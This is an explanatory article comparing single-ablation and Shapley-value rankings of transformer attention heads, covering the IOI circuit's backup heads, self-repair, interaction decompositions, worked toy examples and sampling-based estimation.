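# How Shapley values and single ablation rank attention heads in transformers

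## Attention heads, ablation and backup heads

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between token positions. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total.

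Researchers rank attention heads by importance mainly for pruning, which deletes the least important heads to make a model smaller and faster, and for circuit identification, which looks for the set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. In circuit identification, the ranking gives researchers a shortlist of heads to study. The simplest score, single ablation, measures how much worse the model performs when one head is removed and the rest are left intact. Shapley values, a tool from cooperative game theory, average a head's effect over many cases in which other heads are missing too. The two scores can disagree if a model has backup heads, and experiments since 2022 suggest that models often do.

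### How a head works and how to remove it

For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. A head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions (its attention pattern), uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The other heads in the layer do the same, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), adds its own output. After the last layer the model rescales the vector, a step called LayerNorm, and converts it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

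Since head outputs simply add up, removing one is easy. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head $h$ a gate $\xi_h$ that is either 0 or 1, so that the attention step becomes

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_h \xi_h \,\mathrm{Att}_h(x).$$

With every gate at 1 the model is intact. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ deletes head $h$ and leaves all the weights alone.

This is zero ablation, and zero is a somewhat arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they were never trained without it. Mean ablation therefore replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen input. In all three methods, the head contributes $\xi_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x) + (1-\xi_h)\,a_h$, where $a_h$ is zero, the mean or the random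 draw. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

The choice of replacement value affects rankings a good deal. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage: deletion, where the model loses information the head carried, and spoofing, where the replacement value itself gives later layers misleading information. They scored every attention head and MLP block of GPT-2 small on one task, ablating one component at a time. They then compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which substitutes the head's output on a near-identical prompt with the relevant detail changed. The rank correlations were 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. They also searched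 for the constant replacement that does the least damage. For the median component, that damage was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, and they attribute the remaining 89% to spoofing.

The choice of replacement may matter less for the strongest heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between runs. Still, comparing Shapley values with single ablation means little unless both use the same replacement.

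Single ablation, also called leave-one-out, turns any of these interventions into a score:

$$s(h) = P(\text{all heads}) - P(\text{all heads except } h),$$

where $P$ is whatever measure of performance the researcher cares about. A model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads needs $L \times H$ evaluations plus one for the intact model, which is cheap.

Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time from an English–French translation model. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder changed translation quality significantly when removed alone, and removing half of those 8 improved it. They concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". That qualification matters because heads that do little harm when removed alone can evidently do much more when removed together. When they cut the last encoder-decoder attention layer down to its single best head, the model lost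 13.56 points of BLEU (a standard translation score) from a baseline of 36.05. They didn't compute Shapley values or any other joint score in this part of the study, so it doesn't show whether such a score would have ranked the heads better.

The two uses of a ranking also require different information. To prune a model, somebody needs to know how much performance it loses when dozens of heads are removed together. The gain in return is fairly modest. Michel and colleagues removed half the heads from BERT, a 144-head text classifier in their set-up, and it ran up to 17.5% faster, but only at large batch sizes. Somebody mapping a circuit needs to know which heads take part in a behaviour. One circuit in GPT-2 small made it hard to avoid asking whether those should include heads that are idle until another part of the model breaks.

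### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. For GPT-2 small, this difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

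"Interpretability in the Wild" traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads. The procedure is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
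| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Lower the name-movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute little until the name-movers are gone |

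Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces a head's output only along its direct route to some later point and holds the other heads fixed to isolate the head's direct contribution. Three heads in the late layers stood out for pushing the output towards the right name. These name-movers copy names quite generally. When given a name, each put it among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

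Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name-movers. They mean-ablated all three name-movers at once and expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then ran path patching again on the ablated model. Heads that had made small direct contributions towards the right name were now the main contributors. The negative name-movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it.

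Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* from a different baseline, where the margin fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. When they removed the backups along with the name-movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

The label "backup" is loosely defined, yet later studies treat these eight heads as the right answer when they test a ranking method. Wang and colleagues picked the heads that had an effect above 2% after the removal and did not already belong to another class, and they call that threshold arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name-movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, head 11.2 favours the wrong name, and head 9.7 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and writes negatively.

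Ordinary tests of a circuit also fail to show that backup heads are missing from it. The full 26-head circuit, run with everything else ablated, came within 0.46 of the whole model's logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backups and no negative heads came within 0.1. The smaller circuit's gaps appeared only when Wang and colleagues removed further heads from both the circuit and the model and compared what remained. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of that test, in which a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between circuit and model, 87% of the original logit difference. GPT-2 small may well have more redundancy than the eight heads labelled as backups account for.

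### Self-repair beyond one circuit

Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor models with backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

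Their experiment removed whole attention layers, not single heads, using resample ablation on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers change in response. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also break later computation.

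McGrath and colleagues traced the compensation to two downstream sources. A later attention layer increased its contribution, which is the Hydra effect of the paper's title. Late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation explained 92% of the variance in downstream changes, nearly all of it through the MLPs.

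The move from layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to general text, came with Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They resample-ablated heads one at a time in several model families, on text like that used in training, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then the rest of the network has supplied 0.3.

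Many heads in later layers showed self-repair by this measure, across model sizes. The repair was rarely complete on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the original effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains self-repair, and neither of the two they identify involves a backup head.

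The first is LayerNorm, whose final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get the figure and treat it as a rough indication.

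The second mechanism is in the MLPs. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the $0.7x$ difference counts as repair. In the last MLP layer, a few such neurons often account for much of the repair, but which neurons these are varies by token. For the head they examined most closely, no neuron was among the top ten neurons for repair on more than 16% of tokens.

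The second case looks more like the release of an opposing effect than the activation of a backup. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation in general works this way. On this account, the opposing component is already active in the intact model, and ablation merely records the release of its opposition. The argument rests on tests in four instruction-tuned models and on the IOI circuit. It fits the negative name-movers well, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already explained their role in self-repair in much the same way. *Copy Suppression* also found that the backup heads do not seem to depend on the same signal.

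Measurements in a larger model suggest that both processes occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated the ten top-ranked retrieval heads (heads that fetch an answer from earlier in the text) in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. It attributes 0.32 of that to released suppression and 0.51 to larger contributions from the remaining components. When twenty or more heads were ablated, those added contributions were at least twice the released suppression.

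It is less clear how much self-repair distorts a ranking of heads. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about its effect on circuit work, because the few heads that matter most still stand out after losing a large fraction of their measured effect. They worry more about borderline heads and about narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete. IOI seems to be one of those tasks.

Redundant heads are harder to rank. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that if two components do the same job, removing either one makes it look unimportant, while removing both shows that the job matters. Gong and colleagues argue that single ablation can understate the importance of both a primary head and its dormant backup, because other heads compensate when the primary is removed and the backup is inactive while the primary is intact. A score that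 tests each head while others are missing could in principle correct both errors. But when LayerNorm or MLP neurons compensate for the removed head, there is no backup head to identify.

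## How single ablation and the Shapley value score the same heads

Testing a head while others are missing requires a performance number for every possible set of active heads. The terms used here come from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. The players are attention heads, and a coalition $S$ is the set of heads left active in one run of the model. The value function $v$ assigns a performance number to each coalition.

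Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, set up this game for XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. They used the same 0-or-1 gates as Michel and colleagues, measured accuracy $M$ on 512 examples, and subtracted the accuracy of the model with every head removed:

$$v(S) = M(S) - M(\emptyset).$$

The subtraction makes $v(\emptyset) = 0$, so $v$ counts only what the heads add to the parts of the model that always run, such as the MLPs.

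A head's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in $v$ when the head joins it:

$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

If $N$ is the full set of $n$ heads, single ablation is the marginal contribution to one particular coalition, namely all the other heads:

$$s(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, uses every coalition. Imagine switching the heads on one at a time in a random order and noting how much performance changes when head $i$ comes on. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all $n!$ orders:

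$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of heads that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the score to the filters of image-recognition networks and wrote it as a sum over coalitions:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{\Delta_i(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

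This version averages head $i$'s marginal contribution over all coalitions of a given size, then averages those results over the $n$ possible sizes. Only one coalition contains all the other heads, so the single-ablation score has a weight of $1/n$. For GPT-2 small that is 1/144, or about 0.7%. Half of the weight falls on coalitions of fewer than 72 heads, where the model is badly damaged. Ghorbani and Zou found that performance in the image networks drops to or near zero once a coalition is small enough. An exact calculation for 144 heads would need about $2 \times 10^{43}$ coalitions, so researchers estimate the Shapley value by sampling.

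### Interactions

Both scores become easier to compare once $v$ is split into interactions. The interaction of a group $T$ is

$$m(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, v(R).$$

For one head, $m(\{i\})$ is just $v(\{i\})$, the performance the head achieves with all others removed. For two heads it is $v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$, the amount by which the pair does better or worse than the sum of its members. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Game theorists call these quantities Harsanyi dividends. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, uses them to value the stored memories of AI agents, and describes a dividend as the part of the value that a set creates jointly and none of its smaller subsets creates. Adding up the interactions inside a coalition recovers its value:

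$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} m(T).$$

Switching on head $i$ therefore adds exactly those interactions that involve $i$ and heads already on. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this for the input features of a model, and the algebra is the same for heads:

$$\Delta_i(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} m(R \cup \{i\}).$$

When $S$ contains all the other heads, this becomes the single-ablation score:

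$$s(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T).$$

For the Shapley value, consider when a given interaction $m(T)$ enters the running total. It does so at the moment the last member of $T$ comes on. In a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each collects an equal share:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

Single ablation counts an interaction in full for every head involved in it, while the Shapley value divides it among them. If the heads don't interact, the two scores are identical.

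A polynomial from *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) puts both scores on one scale:

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T)\, t^{|T|-1}.$$

$g_i(t)$ is head $i$'s expected marginal contribution when each other head is independently active with probability $t$. Setting $t = 1$ gives single ablation. Averaging $g_i(t)$ over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because the average of $t^{k-1}$ on that interval is $1/k$. Setting $t = 1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

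### A primary head and its backup

Take a model with three heads. The primary head P is worth 2.5 on its own, the backup B is worth 2.0 on its own, and the two together are worth 2.5, so B adds nothing while P is active. A third head, C, always adds 0.5. The eight coalitions then have these values:

| Active heads | Value | Active heads | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | P, B | 2.5 |
| P | 2.5 | P, C | 3.0 |
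| B | 2.0 | B, C | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | P, B, C | 3.0 |

Single ablation scores each head by how far the model's value falls from 3.0 when that head is removed. Removing either P or C leaves 2.5, so each scores 0.5. Removing B leaves 3.0, so B scores 0. By this measure P, the main head for the behaviour, ties with C, a minor one, and B, the backup, looks useless.

For the Shapley value, three heads can come on in six orders:

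| Order | P adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, B, C | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| P, C, B | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, P, C | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| B, C, P | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| C, P, B | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, P | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Now P ranks first, B second and C last. The same scores can be calculated from the interactions. The single-head terms are 2.5 for P, 2.0 for B and 0.5 for C, and the only other non-zero term is $m(\{P,B\}) = 2.5 - 2.5 - 2.0 = -2.0$. Single ablation subtracts the full 2.0 from both P and B, leaving 0.5 and 0, while the Shapley value subtracts half of it from each, leaving 1.5 and 1.0.

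Removing P first reveals B's importance. Without P, the model's value is 2.5, and removing B as well lowers it to 0.5, a loss of 2.0. Single ablation gives B a score of zero, the same as a head that has no effect under any circumstances. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact model can reliably distinguish these two kinds of head, so their method, conditional co-ablation, compares each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads.

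B's polynomial is $2.0 - 2.0t$ and C's is a constant 0.5, so they cross at $t = 0.75$. In this example, a joint-ablation score ranks B above C if it keeps each of the other heads with a probability below 0.75.

The sign of an interaction depends on the starting point, so two papers can give the same interaction opposite signs. Gong and colleagues start from the intact model and add up the damage from removing heads. Removing P and B together causes damage of 2.5, but removing them separately causes damage of 0.5 and 0, so the interaction is $+2.0$ by their definition, whereas $m$ is $-2.0$. The Shapley value is the same from either starting point, because switching heads off in reverse order produces the same marginal contributions. Starting from the intact model, a head's Shapley value equals its single-ablation score plus an equal share of each interaction that involves it. For B, that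 is $0 + 2.0/2 = 1.0$.

GPT-2 small contains something close to P. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured every head in two ways on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, each pairing a normal prompt with a corrupted one that had no repeated name. The first test, a form of single ablation, ran the normal prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. The second ran the corrupted prompt and restored that one head. Restoring name-mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th. The gap of $-2.281$ is its interaction with the rest of the model. The 2.575 is not quite $v(\{i\})$, because later heads remain active in the corrupted run and can react to the restored head, but the pattern closely resembles that of P.

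The four of the eight documented backup heads that behave most like name-movers ranked between 4th and 12th when restored and between 15th and 128th when removed, which looks like B. But three of them had almost the same effect with or without the three name-movers present, so they must interact mainly with something else. Head 10.2 behaves more like a backup for the name-movers, since removing it lowered performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the name-movers were gone.

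### Two heads in series

Single ablation scores redundant heads too low and heads that depend on each other too high. Suppose head X finds a piece of information and head Y uses it, so that the two together are worth 2.0 and either one alone is worth nothing. A third head, Z, is independent of both and worth 1.5. The only interaction is $m(\{X,Y\}) = 2.0$.

Removing either X or Y alone lowers the model's value by 2.0, so single ablation gives each a score of 2.0 and ranks Z last with 1.5. This counts the same effect twice, so the three scores sum to 5.5 even though the model's total value is 3.5. The Shapley value splits the 2.0 equally, giving X and Y 1.0 each, which puts Z first.

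Both rankings are defensible. Removing X does eliminate an effect of 2.0, so the single-ablation order is better for finding the head whose failure would do the most damage. Z does the most by itself, which supports the Shapley order. The Shapley order is harder to defend when chains are longer. If an effect worth 2.0 needs five heads in a row, each scores 0.4, and an independent head worth 0.5 outranks all five, even though losing any one of them would destroy an effect four times as large.

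The IOI circuit has a lot of this structure, since its S-inhibition heads rely on the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairings of four S-inhibition heads with nine of these earlier heads, and in every pair, removing either head made the other matter less. Restoring the nine earlier heads one at a time in the corrupted run had little effect, and only one of them ranked in the top 26, whereas all nine did under single removal. A ranking that ignored all interactions would therefore miss much of the circuit.

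The same experiment contains a large-scale example. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only the 26 circuit heads lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads therefore reduced the logit difference when the circuit heads were replaced. In the intact model they increased it, since replacing only those 118 heads lowered it by 1.44.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not compute Shapley values, but their averages are enough to calculate them if we treat the circuit and the remaining heads as two players. The Shapley value is 3.50 for the circuit and 0.18 for the remaining heads. Removing one group at a time would give scores of 4.75 and 1.44. Most of the apparent importance of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit being present, and the Shapley value assigns half of that joint effect to the circuit.

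### When the two scores agree

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim to prove that leave-one-out values cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. They consider explanations of language-model predictions in general, so a player can be a token, an embedding or a neuron, and the payoff can be any quality of the prediction, such as its correctness or the model's confidence. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

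The condition is that at least one player changes the payoff of some coalition other than the coalition of all other players. The proof then divides the $n!$ orders into two groups. In a fraction $1/n$ of them player $i$ comes last, and its marginal contribution is its leave-one-out value. The other orders contribute everything else:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n}\, s(i) + (\text{contributions from orders where } i \text{ is not last}).$$

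Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take the second term to be non-zero under their condition and conclude that $\varphi_i$ and $s(i)$ cannot be equal. They add that real models almost always meet the condition.

The last step doesn't follow, because the two scores are equal when the second term is $(1 - 1/n)\,s(i)$, and nothing prevents that. Head C in the first example adds 0.5 to every coalition, so it meets this condition and both scores give it 0.5. In a model made entirely of such heads, each head's leave-one-out value would equal its Shapley value. The paper's main result, on attention flow (a measure of how much attention passes through each token in a layer), relies on a game of this kind, in which each token adds a fixed amount to the payoff regardless of the others.

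In the degenerate case, the second term is zero for every player and $\varphi_i$ equals $s(i)/n$, so the two methods give different scores unless the scores are zero. For example, X and Y without Z each score 2.0 under single ablation and 1.0 under the Shapley value. The rankings still agree, because the Shapley value divides every single-ablation score by the same $n$.

The interaction formulas give the correct condition. Single ablation and the Shapley value agree for head $i$ exactly when

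$$\sum_{T \ni i}\left(1 - \frac{1}{|T|}\right) m(T) = 0.$$

Either head $i$ has no interactions, or its positive and negative interactions cancel. This is very unlikely to hold for every head in a transformer with self-repair and multi-step circuits, so the paper's practical conclusion still holds even though the proposition as stated is too strong. The proposition also doesn't show how different the two rankings will be, since scores can differ a lot and still put the heads in the same order.

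Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that when the payoff is simply right or wrong, a leave-one-out score on one example can only mark a component as critical or irrelevant. This limit also applies when the components are attention heads.

### What a Shapley value does not show

A high Shapley value alone doesn't show that a head is a backup. A fourth head, D, that contributes 1.0 regardless of the others would have a Shapley value of 1.0, the same as B's, even though D contributes in the intact model and B contributes nothing until P fails.

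Comparing the two scores helps a little. D scores 1.0 on both, whereas B scores 0 under single ablation and 1.0 under the Shapley value, and this gap shows that other heads cover for B. P has the same gap, with scores of 0.5 and 1.5, so the gap doesn't distinguish a primary head from its backup or show which head covers for which. The gap can also disappear when a head is redundant with one partner and in series with another, because its interactions can be $-2.0$ and $+2.0$, which cancel in both formulas.

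Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue against using a single number as the score. Their proof is about scores for pairs of features in a small logic problem, where the label depends on three inputs jointly and no pair is informative. They propose three numbers per feature, based on how its marginal contribution varies between coalitions. The unique part is the lowest marginal contribution, the redundant part is the drop from the feature's solo value to that minimum, and the synergistic part is the rise from its solo value to the maximum.

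By this method, B has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 2.0 and no synergy, while D has a unique part of 1.0 and nothing else. X and Y are purely synergistic. The profile distinguishes all the cases here that the Shapley value does not, though P and B still differ only in the size of their unique part.

They tried the method on ten heads of the IOI circuit, few enough to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions under mean ablation. The marginal contribution of S-inhibition head 8.6 ranged from 0.320 to 1.815 depending on which of the other nine were active. For name-mover 9.6 it ranged from $-1.214$ to about 0.19. A Shapley value averages these contributions, so it doesn't show how much they vary. But the ten heads included none of the eight documented backups, and they compared the method only with patching one head at a time, so the experiment doesn't test whether the profile finds backups better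 than a Shapley ranking would.

Large redundant groups cause a different problem, because the Shapley value divides their shared effect among all the heads. Suppose any one of $k$ interchangeable heads is enough to produce an effect worth $w$. In any order, the first of these heads to be turned on adds $w$ and the others add nothing. Each head is first equally often, so each has a Shapley value of $w/k$. With $w = 2.5$, two such heads get 1.25 each and outrank C at 0.5. Five heads tie with C. Ten heads get 0.25 each and rank below C, although together they are worth five times as much as C.

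Single ablation does even worse, because it gives every member of the group a score of zero once $k$ is at least two. But Shapley values may still not put backups at the top of a list. If the IOI circuit's three name-movers and eight backups were all interchangeable, each would get about 9% of the credit for their shared effect. They are not, so the credit is probably less diluted than that.

One remedy is to treat the whole group as one player and switch all its members on and off together, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest for groups of tokens. The ten heads would then have a combined score of 2.5. However, this requires knowing the group beforehand, and finding it is often the purpose of the analysis.

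### Whether the axioms matter for a ranking

The usual case for the Shapley value is that no other score satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores of all heads add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two heads that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a head that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if the value function is the sum of two others, each head's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

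Ethayarajh and Jurafsky list the last three as the criteria that single out the Shapley value and mention efficiency as a further property. Single ablation also satisfies those three, since removing interchangeable heads does equal damage, removing a null head does none, and the damage on two sets of prompts adds up. It fails only efficiency. In the first example, the ablation scores total 1.0 when the model is worth 3.0, and with X, Y and Z they total 5.5 instead of 3.5.

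Efficiency is essential for dividing up money, but the total has no obvious importance for a ranking. Multiplying the single-ablation scores of P, B and C by three gives 1.5, 0 and 1.5, which add up to 3.0 as efficiency requires, without changing the order. The rescaled score no longer satisfies additivity, because the multiplier depends on the value function. The four axioms together determine a ranking, but anyone who wants only the order needs a separate reason to require efficiency.

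Efficiency also has a drawback when heads are interchangeable. Together with symmetry, it gives each of ten such heads a tenth of the credit. That division is fair, but it makes the ranking unhelpful for somebody looking for a circuit, who would want all ten near the top.

When pruning P, B and C, which ranking works better depends on how many heads are removed. If only one is removed, it should be B, because removing B doesn't lower the model's value. Single ablation ranks B last, but the Shapley ranking puts C last, and removing C lowers the model's value by 0.5. If two are removed, P should be kept, and the Shapley ranking keeps it. Single ablation removes B first but then has a tie between P and C, and removing P would leave a model with a value of 0.5. Measuring again after removing B would avoid this mistake, since P would then score 2.5. None of the axioms addresses which set of heads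 is best to remove, and a fixed list of scores can't always identify that set.

The Shapley ranking is also more sensitive to the performance measure. Single ablation orders heads by $v(N \setminus \{i\})$ alone, so replacing $v$ with an increasing function of it can create ties but never reverse the order of two heads. Shapley values average differences from many coalitions, so the same change can reorder the heads completely. In the earlier example with heads X, Y and Z, the rest of the model might favour the wrong answer by 1.8 logits on some prompt. If performance is measured by logit difference, Z has the highest Shapley value, 1.5 against 1.0 for X and Y. If it is measured by whether the answer is right, X and Y get 0.5 each and Z gets zero, because X and Y together are enough to make the answer right and Z alone isn't. Single ablation ranks Z last under both measures.

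Some properties of the Shapley value are useful for ranking heads whether or not one accepts its axioms. Held and Yang wanted to find heads that harm performance in particular languages, and they chose Shapley values partly because the sign of the score distinguishes helpful heads from harmful ones. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues uses only magnitudes, so it can't make this distinction. Single ablation also gives signed scores, but Held and Yang's only baselines were the gradient score and random pruning.

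Ghorbani and Zou justify using the Shapley value by its axioms, but write that in most of their applications they care more about identifying the important components than about exact values. This makes the computation easier, because sampling can stop once it has separated the top components from the rest.

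## Estimating Shapley values for attention heads, and what it costs

The formula for a Shapley value uses the model's performance on every coalition of heads. Each of the $n$ heads can be on or off, so there are $2^n$ coalitions to run. Scoring one head takes as many runs as scoring all of them, because every coalition either contains that head or can have it added. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small would need 4,096 runs, and all 144 heads in the model would need $2^{144}$, which is too many to run.

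### Permutation sampling

The Shapley value is an average over orders, and a random sample of orders is enough to estimate an average. The procedure has five steps:

1. Put all the heads in a random order.
2. Measure the performance of the intact model.
3. Remove the first head in the order, measure again, and record the drop as that head's marginal contribution.
4. Remove the next head without restoring the first, record the further drop, and continue until every head is off.
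5. Repeat with new random orders and average the drops recorded for each head.

This automatically gives each coalition the right weight. A coalition $S$ is exactly the set on one side of head $i$ in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, and dividing by $n!$ gives its weight in the Shapley formula. *MeClear* (2026), a method for deciding which stored memories an AI agent should delete, includes this standard derivation.

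One order takes $n+1$ evaluations and provides one measurement for every head. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which applies the method to robot-control models, counts $L(n+1)$ evaluations for $L$ orders. The drops within one order always add up to $v(N)$, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. The estimates therefore satisfy efficiency after a single order, even if they are inaccurate for individual heads.

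The accuracy of a sampled Shapley value depends on how much the head's marginal contribution varies from order to order. If that contribution has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standard error after $L$ orders is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{L}$. In the earlier example with P, B and C, head C adds 0.5 in every order, so one order is enough. The backup B adds 2.0 in half the orders and nothing in the rest. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.0, and the standard error is still 0.1 after 100 orders. Heads that matter only under some conditions, such as backups, require the most sampling.

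In two tests on small games with known exact values, the rankings improved with more orders. *IMPACT-VLA* tried between 2 and 512 orders, 64 times each, in three simulated games. In all three, error fell and rank agreement rose as the number of orders increased, and at 128 orders the average error was below 0.03. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) found the same convergence in small networks of that type. It also tried antithetic sampling, which usually means pairing each order with its reverse, and which added almost no running time. A single pair would give the exact values for P and B, since B comes before P in one order and after it in the other. Neither test involved attention heads or compared the rankings with single ablation.

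### The bandit algorithm of Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou studied two image networks, and plain sampling was too slow for them. The larger network, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou added two shortcuts to the sampling and called the result Truncated Multi-Armed Bandit Shapley.

Truncation stops evaluating an order once the model's performance falls below a threshold. The algorithm then records a contribution of zero for each remaining filter and starts a new order. Removing about 10% of the filters at random was enough to break Inception-v3, so truncation skips more than 90% of the evaluations in a typical order. One appendix gives the threshold as 20% accuracy and another gives it as 10%. With either threshold, the skipped contributions would have been close to zero, so the result should stay near the true Shapley value.

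The other shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which slot machines are worth further plays. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval, with lower end $\varphi_i^{lb}$ and upper end $\varphi_i^{ub}$, around each filter's estimated value. It goes on sampling filter $i$ only while

$$\varphi_i^{lb} + \epsilon < \varphi_{(k)} < \varphi_i^{ub} - \epsilon,$$

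where $\varphi_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest estimate and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Ghorbani and Zou used $k = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$. A filter that is clearly inside or clearly outside the top 100 gets no more samples, and the algorithm stops when no uncertain filters remain.

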